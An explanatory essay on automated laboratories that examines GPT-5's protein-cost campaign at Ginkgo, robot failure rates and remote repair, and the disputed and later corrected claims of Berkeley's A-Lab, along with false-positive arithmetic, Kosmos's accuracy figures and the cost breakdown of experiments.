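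The robots did not produce the $422 figure either. They screened mixtures in the 384-well plates, and people retested the best ones by hand in 2-millilitre tubes, where the mixture gets more oxygen. The cheapest recipe yielded 3.04 grams per litre in the tubes but only 0.29 in the plates. A recipe that cost $430 per gram in the tubes yielded about 0.72 in the plates, so ranking by the robots' measurements would have placed it well above the cheapest one.

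Costs fell in every round, but the biggest improvement came in the fourth, when several things changed almost at once.

| Round | Plates | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | GPT-5 relied on knowledge from its training |
| 2 | 32 | Results from the first round |
| 3 | 64 | Some of the ingredients it had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | Improved DNA and lysate; internet access, a computer and analysis software; Olsen's preprint; more detailed data |
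| 5 | 62 | Much the same set-up as in round 4 |
| 6 | 128 | Experts' criteria for grading GPT-5's reasoning |

Better lysate can make more protein from the same recipe, and the preprint described the recipe that GPT-5 was supposed to beat. To separate these effects, the team could have retested the best mixtures from round 3 with the new lysate and DNA. Any increase in yield would have been due to the materials. Testing Olsen's recipe with Ginkgo's materials would also have helped, because the $698 is based on the yield that Olsen's team measured in its own laboratory. The campaign also did not run another selection method, such as Bayesian optimization, alongside GPT-5, so an acceleration factor cannot be calculated.

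Some evidence suggests that GPT-5 contributed real knowledge. Before it had seen the preprint, it suggested replacing an expensive group of ingredients, the nucleoside triphosphates, with cheaper monophosphates. This substitution was central to Olsen's cost saving. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, mentions GPT-5's suggestion as a success in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). But some of the older recipes that Olsen and colleagues compared already used monophosphates, so GPT-5 may have learned the idea from its training data.

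GPT-5's explanations of its results are harder to assess. It concluded that spermidine, a cheap ingredient, increases yields. In the last round, mixtures with spermidine had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for those without. But GPT-5 varied many ingredients at once, and it may have added spermidine mostly to recipes that were already good. Smith and colleagues consider GPT-5's explanations plausible but say the explanations need testing in further experiments.

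### Comparison with a campaign run by people

Ginkgo's robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures on over 580 plates. Olsen and colleagues tested 1,231, about a thirtieth as many. Besides using their own judgment, they used statistical software and a machine learning program, which suggested many of the mixtures. Their campaign took about 175 hours of laboratory work and $8.35 worth of ingredients, not counting the lysate and DNA. With the same exclusions, their recipe cost over 80 percent less than the cheapest earlier recipe.

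Olsen's team spent 175 hours on 1,231 mixtures, or about eight and a half minutes each. Testing 36,000 at that rate would take around 5,100 hours, or two and a half years of 40-hour weeks. Robots made the larger campaign practical, but the human campaign achieved a bigger saving on the ingredients it targeted, with far fewer experiments. One likely reason is that early savings are easier to find than later ones, and GPT-5 had to beat a recipe that Olsen's team had already made cheap.

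The recipe from the human campaign may also work for a wider range of proteins. Olsen and colleagues used theirs to make more than 20 different proteins, including full-length antibodies. Smith and colleagues tried one of GPT-5's best recipes on twelve other proteins. Six were visible on a gel, which separates proteins by size, and a second test detected nine. The two sets of proteins were different, so the counts are not directly comparable, but a recipe tuned to one protein would be expected to work less well for others. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that it has yet to show that the results apply to other proteins and cell-free systems.

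Michael Jewett, who led Olsen's team, told Scientific American that the result was a big deal. But Buntz reports that Jewett also told Nature that the new recipe was "broadly similar" to his own, and that it was hard to know how much his team's published work had helped GPT-5.

Briefly's *Automated robot 'scientists' spark debate over the future of lab work* reprints Nature's summary of the debate over whether robot laboratories would replace biologists. The protein engineer Philip Romero called such systems the future of biology. Others said that the robots struggle with tasks that require dexterity and may not be useful for experiments without a clear measure of progress. Ginkgo's campaign does little to settle this disagreement, because it involved neither kind of work. Its robots mainly moved liquids and plates, and GPT-5 had a single number to improve, the glow of each mixture.

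### How small failure rates add up

The six people had good reason to monitor Ginkgo's laboratory remotely, because even a machine that rarely fails will often stop during an experiment with many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, and failures are independent, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ.

| Success rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
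| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A robot that performs each step correctly 99.9 percent of the time will finish a run of 1,000 steps without a fault only about 37 percent of the time. At 99.99 percent per step, it will do so about 90 percent of the time. A laboratory that makes its runs ten times longer must make each step fail about ten times less often to keep the same chance of a run without faults.

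The formula applies only to steps whose failure stops or ruins the whole run. Suppose every mixture on a Ginkgo plate has ten variable ingredients. The 312 wells with test mixtures then need 3,120 transfers, and at 99.9 percent reliability about three will fail. Each failure normally spoils one copy of one mixture, leaving three good copies, but dropping the plate would spoil all 312 wells. Designers can therefore tolerate many small errors if they make copies of each mixture, but they need very reliable arms, tracks and incubators.

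Failures aren't fully independent either. A plate that sits slightly out of place may cause the next hundred steps to fail. Wu and colleagues, who study such breakdowns at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, observe that engineers often program robotic arms to move to fixed positions, which works only if every object is exactly where it should be. A person would reach a centimetre further for a misplaced vial, but such an arm will miss it or knock it over.

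### Lessons from a laboratory without air

The formula also assumes that somebody has already found a procedure that machines can carry out. *Navigating the path to autonomy* (Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago spent much of its effort finding one. The team wanted solvents in which the charged molecules of a certain type of battery survive for a long time. Oxygen destroys these molecules, so the team had to do everything without air. The best solvents took the longest to test, because the molecules decayed so slowly in them.

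The team tried four ways of measuring the decay. Its usual method, which detects the unpaired electrons of the charged molecules, is very reliable, but someone has to fill thin glass tubes by hand inside a glovebox, a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves. In an earlier project, 15 combinations of molecule and solution took four months of instrument time.

The second method, nuclear magnetic resonance, came with a robot that could handle 120 tubes. Standard caps for the tubes let in air, and the usual airtight tubes did not fit the robot's gripper, so the researchers made their own seals by hand from silicone rubber and paraffin wax. Each measurement took three to five minutes, so they struggled to follow more than ten samples at once. The signals also overlapped and shifted so much that people had to help interpret them.

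Gas chromatography, which separates the substances in a sample, produced clearer signals. But the machine's needle pierced the seal of the vial each time it took a sample, and air leaked in through the hole. Surrounding the instrument with nitrogen helped but did not solve the problem. So the team prepared many separate vials and made 500 injections over 50 days, which was expensive and wasteful.

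The team settled on a plate reader, which measures how the colour of the solutions fades as the molecules decay. It gives less chemical information than the other methods but can follow hundreds of samples at once. In the first trial, air passed through the film covering the plate and bleached the solutions from the top down. The team then bought a second reader and put it inside a glovebox, next to a robot that prepares the plates. With it, the laboratory could test 768 samples a week.

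The plates then caused trouble, because most are made for biologists, who work with water, and battery solvents attacked the plastic. In a polystyrene plate, one well turned black almost immediately, and several others followed within ten days. Solvent also condensed on the inside of the seal and distorted the light measurements. Plates with narrow round wells reduced this problem but required the robot to be more precise. Once, the robot was slightly misaligned and picked up the whole plate while trying to collect more liquid.

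Each of these problems has a technical solution, and the team found enough solutions to get the laboratory working. The supply of chemicals then became the main limit. The study involved about 150 chemicals, and somebody had to obtain each one and remove the dissolved air from it by hand. The researchers had to order more than half of them, often from small suppliers. Using software to choose the experiments reduced the number needed by a factor of only two to three compared with a well-designed random trial, which is a below-average improvement. The team stopped while it was still finding promising solvents, because each new one had come to require too much effort.

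Robertson and colleagues conclude that the software is often the easiest part of a self-driving laboratory. Their laboratory is a single case, and a difficult one, because it had to keep out every trace of oxygen, which most laboratories do not. But many kinds of experiment have some requirement that standard equipment does not meet.

### Repairs at night and from a distance

A-Lab, the robotic laboratory for inorganic powders at the University of California, Berkeley, runs around the clock. (Whether it has discovered as many new materials as its builders first reported is disputed.) Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the work stops if a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out at night. The robots cannot always reset themselves, so the system e-mails and messages a graduate student, who can log in from bed, look through the laboratory's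 cameras and try to fix the problem.

Some of these problems arise because manufacturers design laboratory equipment for people. Early on, the Berkeley team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so the robots could start it.

A person at home can restart a program, but picking up a broken jar requires someone in the lab or a robot under human control. Wu and colleagues tested such a robot in 2026. The operator watches video from a camera on the robotic arm's wrist and steers the arm with a mouse-like device that senses movement and rotation in three dimensions. Six people with little experience of remote control attempted 86 repairs of three types. The easiest was to finish moving a vial after the robot had stopped halfway, another was to find a missing vial holder and put it in place, and the hardest was to pick up a vial that the robot had dropped.

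The operators succeeded in 70.5 percent of the trials when one knob controlled all movements and rotations of the arm. When separate keys controlled two of the rotations, they succeeded in 80.4 percent and were about 26 seconds faster on average. The difference in success could be partly due to chance, because few people took part. Even with the better controls, roughly one repair in five failed, for example because the arm collided with something or stretched too far. After such a failure, a real laboratory might well have to send someone into the room.

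Practice would probably help. In a second test, eight people steered the arm around obstacles to line up two markers. Fewer than half succeeded on each of the first two attempts, but all eight succeeded on the sixth. An operator also used the arm to clean up a simulated chemical spill, sort glassware, throw away sharp waste and wipe a to-do list off a whiteboard. This shows that one arm can do many different jobs, but not how reliably it does them.

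Remote repair saves the operator a trip and keeps people away from dangerous chemicals, but it is still human intervention, because the operator has to find out what went wrong and decide what to do. A laboratory that handles all its breakdowns this way is no more autonomous than before, although one operator could perhaps look after several laboratories.

Wu and colleagues staged the faults themselves, so their success rates indicate how well people can repair a laboratory, not how often it needs repair. The accounts of Ginkgo's campaign, Argonne's laboratory and A-Lab describe many kinds of intervention but do not give a rate either. A figure such as interventions per 1,000 steps would make it much easier to compare laboratories and see whether they are improving.

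### Whether machines can rescue themselves

The next advance would be for machines to recover from faults without help. If they can fix a fraction r of all faults, each step requires human intervention with probability (1 − p)(1 − r). The table assumes that each step succeeds 99.9 percent of the time (p = 0.999) and that the robot carries out one step every 30 seconds.

| Share of faults the machine fixes | Chance that 1,000 steps need no intervention | Average time between interventions |
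|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 8 hours |
| 90% | 90% | 3.5 days |
| 99% | 99% | 35 days |

Fixing 90 percent of faults automatically reduces human interventions as much as making every step ten times more reliable. At 99 percent, a student at Berkeley might go a month without being woken by a fault. But unless the machine can fix every possible fault, somebody will eventually have to step in. If the laboratory also runs ten times as many steps per week, raising the share of faults fixed automatically from 0 to 90 percent leaves the number of interventions per week unchanged, although there are far fewer per experiment.

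Random faults are the easiest to fix, because the machine can try again. If a gripper misses a vial once in 1,000 attempts for no lasting reason, it will miss twice in a row only once in a million. Trying again doesn't help when the vial is missing or the bottle is empty. The machine then has to identify the cause and have another way to reach its goal, such as a spare bottle. As engineers deal with the common causes, the remaining faults are likely to be unusual ones, which are harder to anticipate.

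A machine also has to detect when something is wrong. Ginkgo's robots completed the plate that contained only two sugars, and Argonne's first reader kept measuring while air bleached the samples. Faults like these produce bad data without triggering an alert at night. A laboratory can catch the bad data with control samples and repeated measurements, or a person may discover it later. A low intervention rate is a good sign only if the laboratory also checks for such faults.

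Finally, many interventions are needed even when nothing goes wrong. Each of Ginkgo's test plates needed its own plate of source ingredients, and people loaded the supplies. If a robot can store enough for 20 test plates, a campaign of 580 needs 29 loadings even if nothing breaks. Larger stores would need fewer refills, but people would still have to do them unless other machines did. Robertson and colleagues list restocking, checking the quality of chemicals, preparing samples, cleaning containers and disposing of waste among the tasks that today's self-driving laboratories have barely begun to automate. These tasks grow with the number of experiments, so the team warns that faster robots can raise labour costs and exhaust the people who serve them, much as the first partly mechanized factories often relied more heavily on unskilled workers.

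## How measurements become accepted findings

Even a robot that never needed help would produce only raw signals, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. A chain of programs called a data pipeline cleans, labels and analyses these signals. Some sciences automated this work decades ago because their instruments produce far more data than people could look at. Errors are harder to notice in a data pipeline than in the handling of liquids and plates, because a dropped vial usually stops the machine, while a wrong conclusion is recorded along with the right ones.

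### From signal to report

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile repeatedly photographs the southern sky with a 3,200-megapixel camera to find objects that move or change in brightness. Calibration programs correct for differences in sensitivity between pixels and work out which point in the sky each pixel shows. The software then subtracts an older image of the same area to remove everything that has stayed the same. Filtering programs remove false changes, such as satellite trails and camera flaws. Labelling programs compare each remaining spot with catalogues of known stars and asteroids, and analysis programs measure its brightness and position. The observatory then sends out an alert so that other telescopes can look at the object before it fades.

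The observatory's designers planned for up to ten million alerts a night. An astronomer reading one per second for ten hours would get through 36,000, or less than 0.4 percent of them. Other programs therefore sort the alerts and send each research team only the kinds it has requested, such as possible exploding stars.

The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva produces far more data than anyone could store. Bunches of protons cross up to 40 million times a second inside its largest detectors. Fast electronics pick out about 100,000 of those crossings a second, and computers then keep a few thousand. All but roughly one crossing in 10,000 are permanently discarded. Physicists decide beforehand which patterns to keep, such as a particle that flies out sideways with a lot of energy. If an unknown particle left a pattern that was not on their list, the system could discard it every time.

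The drug company Recursion, by contrast, has stored more than 50 petabytes of data. Its robots in Salt Lake City grow cells on plates with 1,536 wells, treat them and photograph them through microscopes. Scientific American reports that the system can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, which is about 1,430 plates if each well counts as one experiment. An AI system analyses the images, and the company uses the results to map biological processes and look for drug targets.

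In cell-imaging experiments, software usually turns each image into a long list of numbers that describe the cells' appearance. If cells treated with a certain chemical look like cells in which a certain gene is switched off, the chemical may act on the same process as the gene. A laboratory that keeps its images can analyse them again with better software, which is impossible for collision data that a particle detector has discarded. But no software can find a protein that nobody made visible when the cells were photographed.

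| | What people fix beforehand | What software does | What people decide afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Hadron Collider | Which patterns to keep | Discards most crossings and reconstructs the paths of particles in the rest | Whether an unexpected signal is a new particle or a misunderstood detector |
| Rubin Observatory | The survey plan and how large a change must be to count | Finds, labels and reports changes | Which objects deserve time on other telescopes |
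| Recursion | The cells, the treatments and the way of photographing them | Compares images and ranks similarities | Which results to follow up and which drug candidates to test in patients |

In all three cases, people still review the pipeline's output before announcing a discovery. The builders of A-Lab, the Berkeley powder laboratory, tried to automate more of that last step.

### How A-Lab identified its powders

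A-Lab's builders took its targets from the Materials Project, a database of compounds whose properties researchers have calculated by computer, including many that nobody was known to have made. The team kept compounds that should be stable and removed any with radioactive, toxic or very rare elements. It also removed compositions that appeared in a standard handbook or in a collection of recipes from more than 24,000 publications. That left 432 candidates. Of these, 146 were expected to survive in air, and the team chose 58 whose ingredients it could easily get.

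For each target, a program trained on published recipes suggested up to five sets of ingredients, and another program suggested a temperature. Robots weighed the powders, mixed them with ethanol and small ceramic balls, and baked them at the chosen temperature for four hours. They then ground up the product and scanned it with X-rays for eight minutes.

If less than half of the product was the target, another program looked for a better recipe. For example, the ingredients in the early recipes for CaFe₂P₂O₉, a phosphate of calcium and iron, first formed two other compounds that had almost no tendency to react further. The program then picked ingredients that had not been observed to react this way. These formed a different intermediate compound, which released about ten times as much energy when it turned into the target. The target then made up 75 percent of the product.

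All of this depended on knowing what was in each powder. The atoms in a crystal form a regular pattern, so the crystal reflects X-rays strongly only at certain angles. The resulting pattern of peaks serves as a fingerprint for the compound. A mixture produces several overlapping patterns, which chemists separate with a method called Rietveld refinement. They propose a structure for each compound, calculate the X-ray pattern the mixture should produce, and adjust the structures and amounts until the calculated pattern matches the measured one.

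A-Lab used two programs for this. The first, a neural network, predicted which compounds were present. It was trained on simulated patterns, 200 for each known compound that the ingredients might form. The target's pattern was also simulated, since the laboratory had no measured one. The second program carried out the Rietveld refinement to confirm the prediction and estimate the amounts.

The second program had very little training for such a varied task. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) trained it on eight X-ray patterns, all from samples of the same lithium manganese oxide, and then tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds, according to the supplement to *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. A-Lab's targets, by contrast, contained 33 elements and had about 40 types of structure.

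### What the chemists objected to

The original version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 of its 58 targets in 17 days. To the best of the team's knowledge, 52 of the 58 had no previous synthesis reports. The team made two more targets by regrinding and reheating some of the failures by hand, for a total of 43.

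Within days, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticized the X-ray analysis on social media. Leslie Schoop of Princeton University joined him in a full re-examination. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) were impressed by the robots and the choice of recipes but concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials.

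They examined all 43 products and counted errors in the 36 that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, meaning that the target made up more than half of the powder. They found problems with the analysis of 35. In 18 cases, the calculated pattern matched the measured one too poorly to support any conclusion, often because it lacked some of the strongest peaks. In eight cases, the analysis used a different structure from the one the database had predicted. Three products were compounds that other researchers had already reported.

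The most common problem, in 24 of the 36, was that A-Lab had probably made a known material in which certain atoms are mixed at random, while the paper claimed a new one in which they are neatly arranged. The random mixing is like shuffling the squares of a chessboard. Databases of calculated compounds contain mostly ordered materials, because random arrangements are much harder to calculate. When such a database lists an ordered compound as unknown, the disordered version may have been known for decades.

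Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two products the team obtained by reheating, is a simple example. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide have the same crystal structure and mix in any proportion. In an ordered Mg₃NiO₄, the magnesium and nickel would take fixed places, which would add a peak at an angle of about 21 degrees. The measured pattern has no such peak.

The spacing of the atoms also fits a random mixture. The crystal's repeating unit is 4.214 ångströms wide in pure magnesium oxide, 4.172 in pure nickel oxide and 4.203 in A-Lab's product (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The product's width is about 26 percent of the way from magnesium oxide to nickel oxide. A random mixture with this formula should be at 25 percent, because one in four of its metal atoms is nickel. A-Lab's product is therefore almost certainly an ordinary mixture of the two oxides, which chemists have studied for many years.

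An ordinary X-ray scan sometimes can't show whether a material is new or already known. For example, tin and antimony have almost the same number of electrons, so they scatter X-rays almost equally, and the ordered and disordered versions of one lead compound containing them produce nearly identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues argue that the known material is then the better explanation, because it accounts for the data without requiring a discovery.

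The basic mistake was to test only whether the new material could explain the data, and not whether a known material or a mixture of known materials could explain them just as well. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they do not claim that their own fits are the best possible, so some of their alternative identifications are uncertain. But the missing peaks and the earlier publications are strong evidence that the A-Lab paper had not established its claims of novelty.

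Only CaFe₂P₂O₉, the phosphate described above, had none of these errors. After the A-Lab team submitted its paper, mineralogists reported a natural mineral with the same composition.

### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab team, replied in December 2023. He wrote that a person could certainly analyse the samples better, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do by itself (Chemistry World, 2024). He also published additional data that, according to VentureBeat, supported the claim that the products contained the right ingredients. But ordered and disordered versions of a compound contain the same elements in the same proportions, so the data could not resolve the most common objection. The team also acknowledged in its reply that "a human in the loop is still required", according to an opinion article in Chemistry World.

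*Nature* published an *Author Correction* by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) more than two years after the original paper. The correction changed both the results and their interpretation.

| | Original version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject in the title | "novel materials" | "inorganic materials" |
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Targets made | 41 (71%) | 36 (63%) |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 4 |
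| Recipes that produced their target | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |
| Novelty | 52 targets believed to be unreported | Targets new to A-Lab; earlier reports exist of the same or similar compositions for many |

The number of targets fell by one because the team had accidentally included a compound in the software's training data. For the other 40 reported successes, team members repeated the X-ray analysis by hand, and outside reviewers assessed their work. They confirmed 36 and found that X-rays alone could not settle the remaining four. (This set of 36 differs from the one that Leeman and colleagues examined. It includes products in which the target made up less than half of the powder, and leaves out the two that people had reheated.)

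Szymanski and colleagues write that readers misinterpreted their novelty claims, and that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". This is hard to reconcile with the original text, which described checking each candidate's novelty against several experimental sources and reported that most of the targets had never been made. The correction does clearly state the current claim, that A-Lab made 36 compounds its software had no recipes for. This is a useful test of automated planning, but it doesn't establish that the compounds were discoveries.

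The correction also did not end the disagreement about the 36. The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, counts a target as made even if its atoms are partly disordered. By that standard, the software was right about at least 36 of 40 products, or 90 percent. If a target counts only when A-Lab made the ordered structure in the database, the success rate is much lower, and it may be zero for materials new to science. Readers therefore need to know exactly which claim was checked to interpret an automated laboratory's accuracy figure.

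Corrections also spread slowly. A one-line summary at the top of the corrected article in PubMed Central, a public archive, still credits A-Lab with discovering 41 novel compounds.

A-Lab's mechanical faults were much easier to count than its mistakes in identification, because each fault paused the task until a person stepped in. Over 18 months and 2,455 samples, its machines reported a fault in an average of 3.9 percent of their tasks, and the rate generally fell as the team learned what could go wrong. Identification mistakes did not pause anything, so nobody had a comparable figure for them until chemists checked the patterns by hand.

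The same problem affects the lists from which such laboratories choose targets. Google DeepMind, which helped select A-Lab's targets, has published GNoME, a database of up to 2.2 million predicted crystals. In April 2024, the Californian chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reported that many of its entries rely on an ordering of metal atoms that is unlikely to exist, according to The Stack. Any laboratory that takes targets from such a list without correcting for this may repeat A-Lab's mistake.

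### Why more experiments produce more false findings

Even a pipeline with no systematic flaw produces more false findings when it processes more experiments. How many of its positive results are true depends on the base rate (the fraction of candidates that really have the effect), the detection rate (the fraction of real effects that the test finds) and the error rate (the fraction of ineffective candidates that the test wrongly reports as positive). If these are b, d and e, the share of positive results that are true is

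bd / (bd + (1 − b)e)

Suppose a laboratory tests 10,000 chemicals, of which 1 percent work. Its test detects 80 percent of those and wrongly reports 5 percent of the others as working. The laboratory will get 80 true positives and 495 false positives, so only about 14 percent of its positive results will be correct, even though the test seems fairly accurate.

| Chemicals tested | Share that work | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are true |
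|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 8,000 | 49,500 | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |

If automation lets the laboratory test a hundred times as many chemicals, the share of true results stays the same, but someone has to deal with 49,500 false positives instead of 495. The share may also fall, because cheaper tests give chemists less reason to pick only promising candidates. The third row shows the result if this lowers the base rate to 0.1 percent.

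One remedy is to demand stronger evidence. Particle physicists usually claim a discovery only if chance alone would produce such a strong signal about once in 3.5 million tries. If a system like Recursion's tested 2.2 million useless treatments in a week, an error rate of 5 percent would produce 110,000 false positives, while the physicists' standard would produce fewer than one on average. But a strict standard also misses real but weak effects, unless the laboratory collects more data on each treatment.

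Another remedy is to repeat every positive test, as the robot scientist Eve did with promising drugs. In the example with 10,000 chemicals, this requires 575 more tests, about 6 percent of the original number. If the errors are independent, 64 of the 80 true positives and about 25 of the 495 false ones test positive again, and the share of positives that are true rises from 14 to 72 percent. Robots are well suited to this repetition, so automation can reduce the problem of random errors as well as cause it.

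Repetition doesn't help much when the errors have a common cause. Suppose half of the 495 false positives come from a flaw in the method, for example because those chemicals glow by themselves and the instrument records the glow as an effect. All of these will pass the second test. The laboratory then has 64 true positives and about 260 false ones, so only 20 percent of the results that passed both tests are true. A-Lab's errors were mostly of this type. It could have baked the same lead compound a hundred times and scanned each sample perfectly, and its software would still have matched the samples to the ordered structure.

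### Analysing data and interpreting them

Since 2023, language models have taken over some of the interpretation that A-Lab's programs could not do. Kosmos, an AI research agent from Edison Scientific, reads papers, writes code to analyse a dataset and reports its conclusions. In the 2025 paper that introduced Kosmos, experts checked 102 statements from three of its reports.

| Type of statement | Correct | Accuracy |
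|---|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claims from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretations that combine results and literature | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

The gap between analysis and interpretation is probably not just chance, but its size is very uncertain. With only 19 interpretations, the underlying accuracy of interpretation could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 77 percent. The figures are also a year old, and language models have improved a lot since then. The agent that picked the best oxidant for a reaction in November 2026 is newer, but it did a single task in which the answer followed fairly directly from the measurements. Its success therefore cannot be used to update the accuracy rate for interpretation.

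Interpretation will probably remain harder than analysis, even if both improve. A program can calculate an average or fit a curve with only the data and a suitable method, but to interpret the result it must also account for what else could have produced the same data. Those alternatives are often missing from both the dataset and the program's model. Adam's software could not account for the possibility that a yeast gene might regulate other enzymes, and A-Lab's could not account for the possibility that atoms of two metals might share the same places in a crystal. Language models can describe both possibilities in general terms, which gives them an advantage over these older programs, but they still have to identify the right one when it applies to a particular result.

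How accurate an agent's interpretations need to be depends on how much work it takes to check them. Suppose 42 percent of them are wrong. A biologist who gets ten and can test each in an afternoon might be happy with about six good ones. If each test takes a year, she would spend about four years on average testing the wrong ones.

### How much of the checking machines can do

Calculations are the easiest claims to check automatically. A second program can analyse the same data with its own code, and if the results disagree, at least one of the programs has made a mistake. This would probably catch many of the errors in Kosmos's data analysis, but not those that both programs make, such as treating four copies of the same sample as four independent experiments.

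Robots can also check whether a measurement is repeatable, but the check is more informative if it uses a different method. In Ginkgo's protein campaign, repeating the tests in the same small wells would not have revealed the cheapest recipe, which did well only in larger tubes. An automated laboratory could run both tests if it had the equipment, but someone has to realize that container size matters.

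A standard program could do much of what Leeman and colleagues did by hand to identify materials. For every sample, it would try to explain the X-ray pattern with known compounds, including disordered ones, and would claim a new material only if all of these failed. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World in 2024 that a knowledgeable person would have to analyse the data until AI systems could handle the mixing of atoms in disordered compounds. This was a limitation of the software at the time, and there is no obvious reason why it should be permanent.

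However, better software cannot extract information that the measurement doesn't contain. When two structures produce the same X-ray pattern, the software should report that the test was inconclusive and request another kind of measurement. Szymanski and colleagues suggest adding electron microscopy and mass spectrometry. These can identify the separate components of a mixture, which would address some of the errors, but an average composition would still not show how the atoms are arranged. Each additional instrument also has to be automated, supplied and maintained.

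Novelty is harder to check, because the claim is that nobody has ever reported the material. A program can search databases, but they are incomplete, and the same material can appear under different names. The compound that A-Lab's paper calls Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ is in a crystal database as Pb₂SnSbO₆.₅, which has the same elements in the same proportions. A program would miss this match if it searched for the exact formula instead of comparing proportions. A language model could find more earlier reports by reading the original papers. A search that finds nothing makes novelty more likely but doesn't prove it, and the researchers who know a family of compounds best may remember a report that no database includes.

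Explanations usually need new experiments. To find out whether spermidine really raises protein yields, as GPT-5 concluded from Ginkgo's data, a laboratory could make pairs of mixtures that are identical except for the spermidine. A machine could design and run this test today, because the rival explanation (that GPT-5 added spermidine mostly to good recipes) is already known. When no one has thought of the rival explanation, neither a person nor a machine can design the experiment that would rule it out. (Whether a confirmed finding is important is a separate question, and a harder one to automate.)

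Before a campaign, laboratories can also test their analysis software on samples whose identity people already know, including some that could be mistaken for discoveries. If A-Lab's team had included 100 known disordered compounds in such a test, it would probably have found the software's main weakness before publishing anything. If the software had identified all 100 correctly, the team could have been fairly confident that the software's error rate on similar samples was below 3 percent. Robots could run the test every week at little cost. Its value depends on the choice of samples, since A-Lab's software would have scored well on a test made up only of ordered compounds.

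## Which costs of an experiment fall and which remain

A robot that repeats a test every week saves wages, but it still uses up chemicals and plastic plates, and somebody has to pay for the robot. The cost of one successful run of an experiment has five parts:

C = L + M + E/N + S/R + F

L is the cost of labour for one run, and M is the cost of materials. E is the price of the equipment, and N is the number of runs it completes before it wears out. S is the cost of setting up the protocol, and R is the number of successful runs that use it. F is the cost of failed runs per successful run. If one run fails for every ten that succeed, F is 0.1 × (L + M + E/N).

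The figures in the next table are invented but plausible for a biochemical test. A run by hand takes an hour of labour at $60 and uses $20 of materials. The instruments for manual runs cost $100,000 and last for 10,000 runs. A robotic system costs $1.6 million, lasts for 100,000 runs and needs four minutes of a person's time per run. Setting up the protocol by hand costs $5,000 and serves 1,000 successful runs, while setting it up on the robot costs $40,000 and serves 10,000. The last column assumes that all labour is free, including the labour for setup.

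| Cost per successful run | By hand | Robot | Robot with free labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | $60 | $4 | $0 |
| Materials | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Equipment | $10 | $16 | $16 |
| Set-up | $5 | $4 | $0 |
| Failed runs | $9 | $4 | $3.60 |
| Total | $104 | $48 | $39.60 |

The robot cuts the cost by more than half, but making the remaining labour free saves only another $8.40. The rest is materials and equipment, including what the failed runs use up. If the machines lasted for 400,000 runs instead of 100,000, the total in the last column would fall to $26.40. It could never fall below $22, the cost of the materials for the successful runs and the failed ones. A robot with too little work is worse than none. If the system completed only 10,000 runs, each successful one would cost over $200, about twice as much as by hand. (And if a laboratory needed a protocol only ten times, the set-up would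 cost more than everything else combined.)

### Whether materials really dominate

Smith and colleagues, who ran the GPT-5 protein campaign in Ginkgo's cloud laboratory, write that reagents and consumables, not personnel, dominate the cost of experiments in autonomous laboratories. OpenAI likewise calls reagent cost the limiting factor once a laboratory runs thousands of reactions. Both statements support the idea that the cost of experiments has a floor, but neither comes with a cost breakdown.

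A rough calculation suggests that chemicals and plastic make up most of the cost of one more plate, but not of the whole campaign. The campaign produced almost 150,000 data points from reactions of 20 microlitres each, which is about three litres of liquid. At about $1,283 per litre, the price of the cheapest new recipe, three litres would cost less than $4,000. Early recipes may have cost several times as much, and some liquid always stays behind in the source plates. Even at $100 per plate, the plastic for all 580 plates would cost only $58,000. Dozens of Ginkgo employees worked on the project at some point in the six months, and their pay almost certainly came to more than that. Once the protocols, software and robots exist, however, another plate needs mainly chemicals and plastic.

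The campaign's headline figure of $422 per gram of protein also covers only the ingredients of the reaction, not the plates, robots or staff. Smith and colleagues calculate that one commercial kit has a list price of $800,000 per gram, although they caution that the two figures are not directly comparable. Part of the gap is probably because the kit's price includes the supplier's staff, equipment and profit, while Ginkgo's own staff prepared the lysate and the $422 excludes their work. A laboratory that buys a kit counts its whole price as materials, so automation at the suppliers could lower the minimum cost of materials too.

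### What companies claim

Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, makes a much bolder claim, which apparently first appeared in Sequoia Capital's interview with him, *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*. Kelly said that less than 5 percent of research spending goes to reagents today, and nearly all the rest to overhead, by which he meant people, laboratory space and regulation. In a robotic laboratory, he said, reagents would make up 90 percent of spending, and each dollar would buy ten times as much data. He gave no data for these figures. Ginkgo sells robotic laboratories, and Kelly hopes to sell reagents for them as well.

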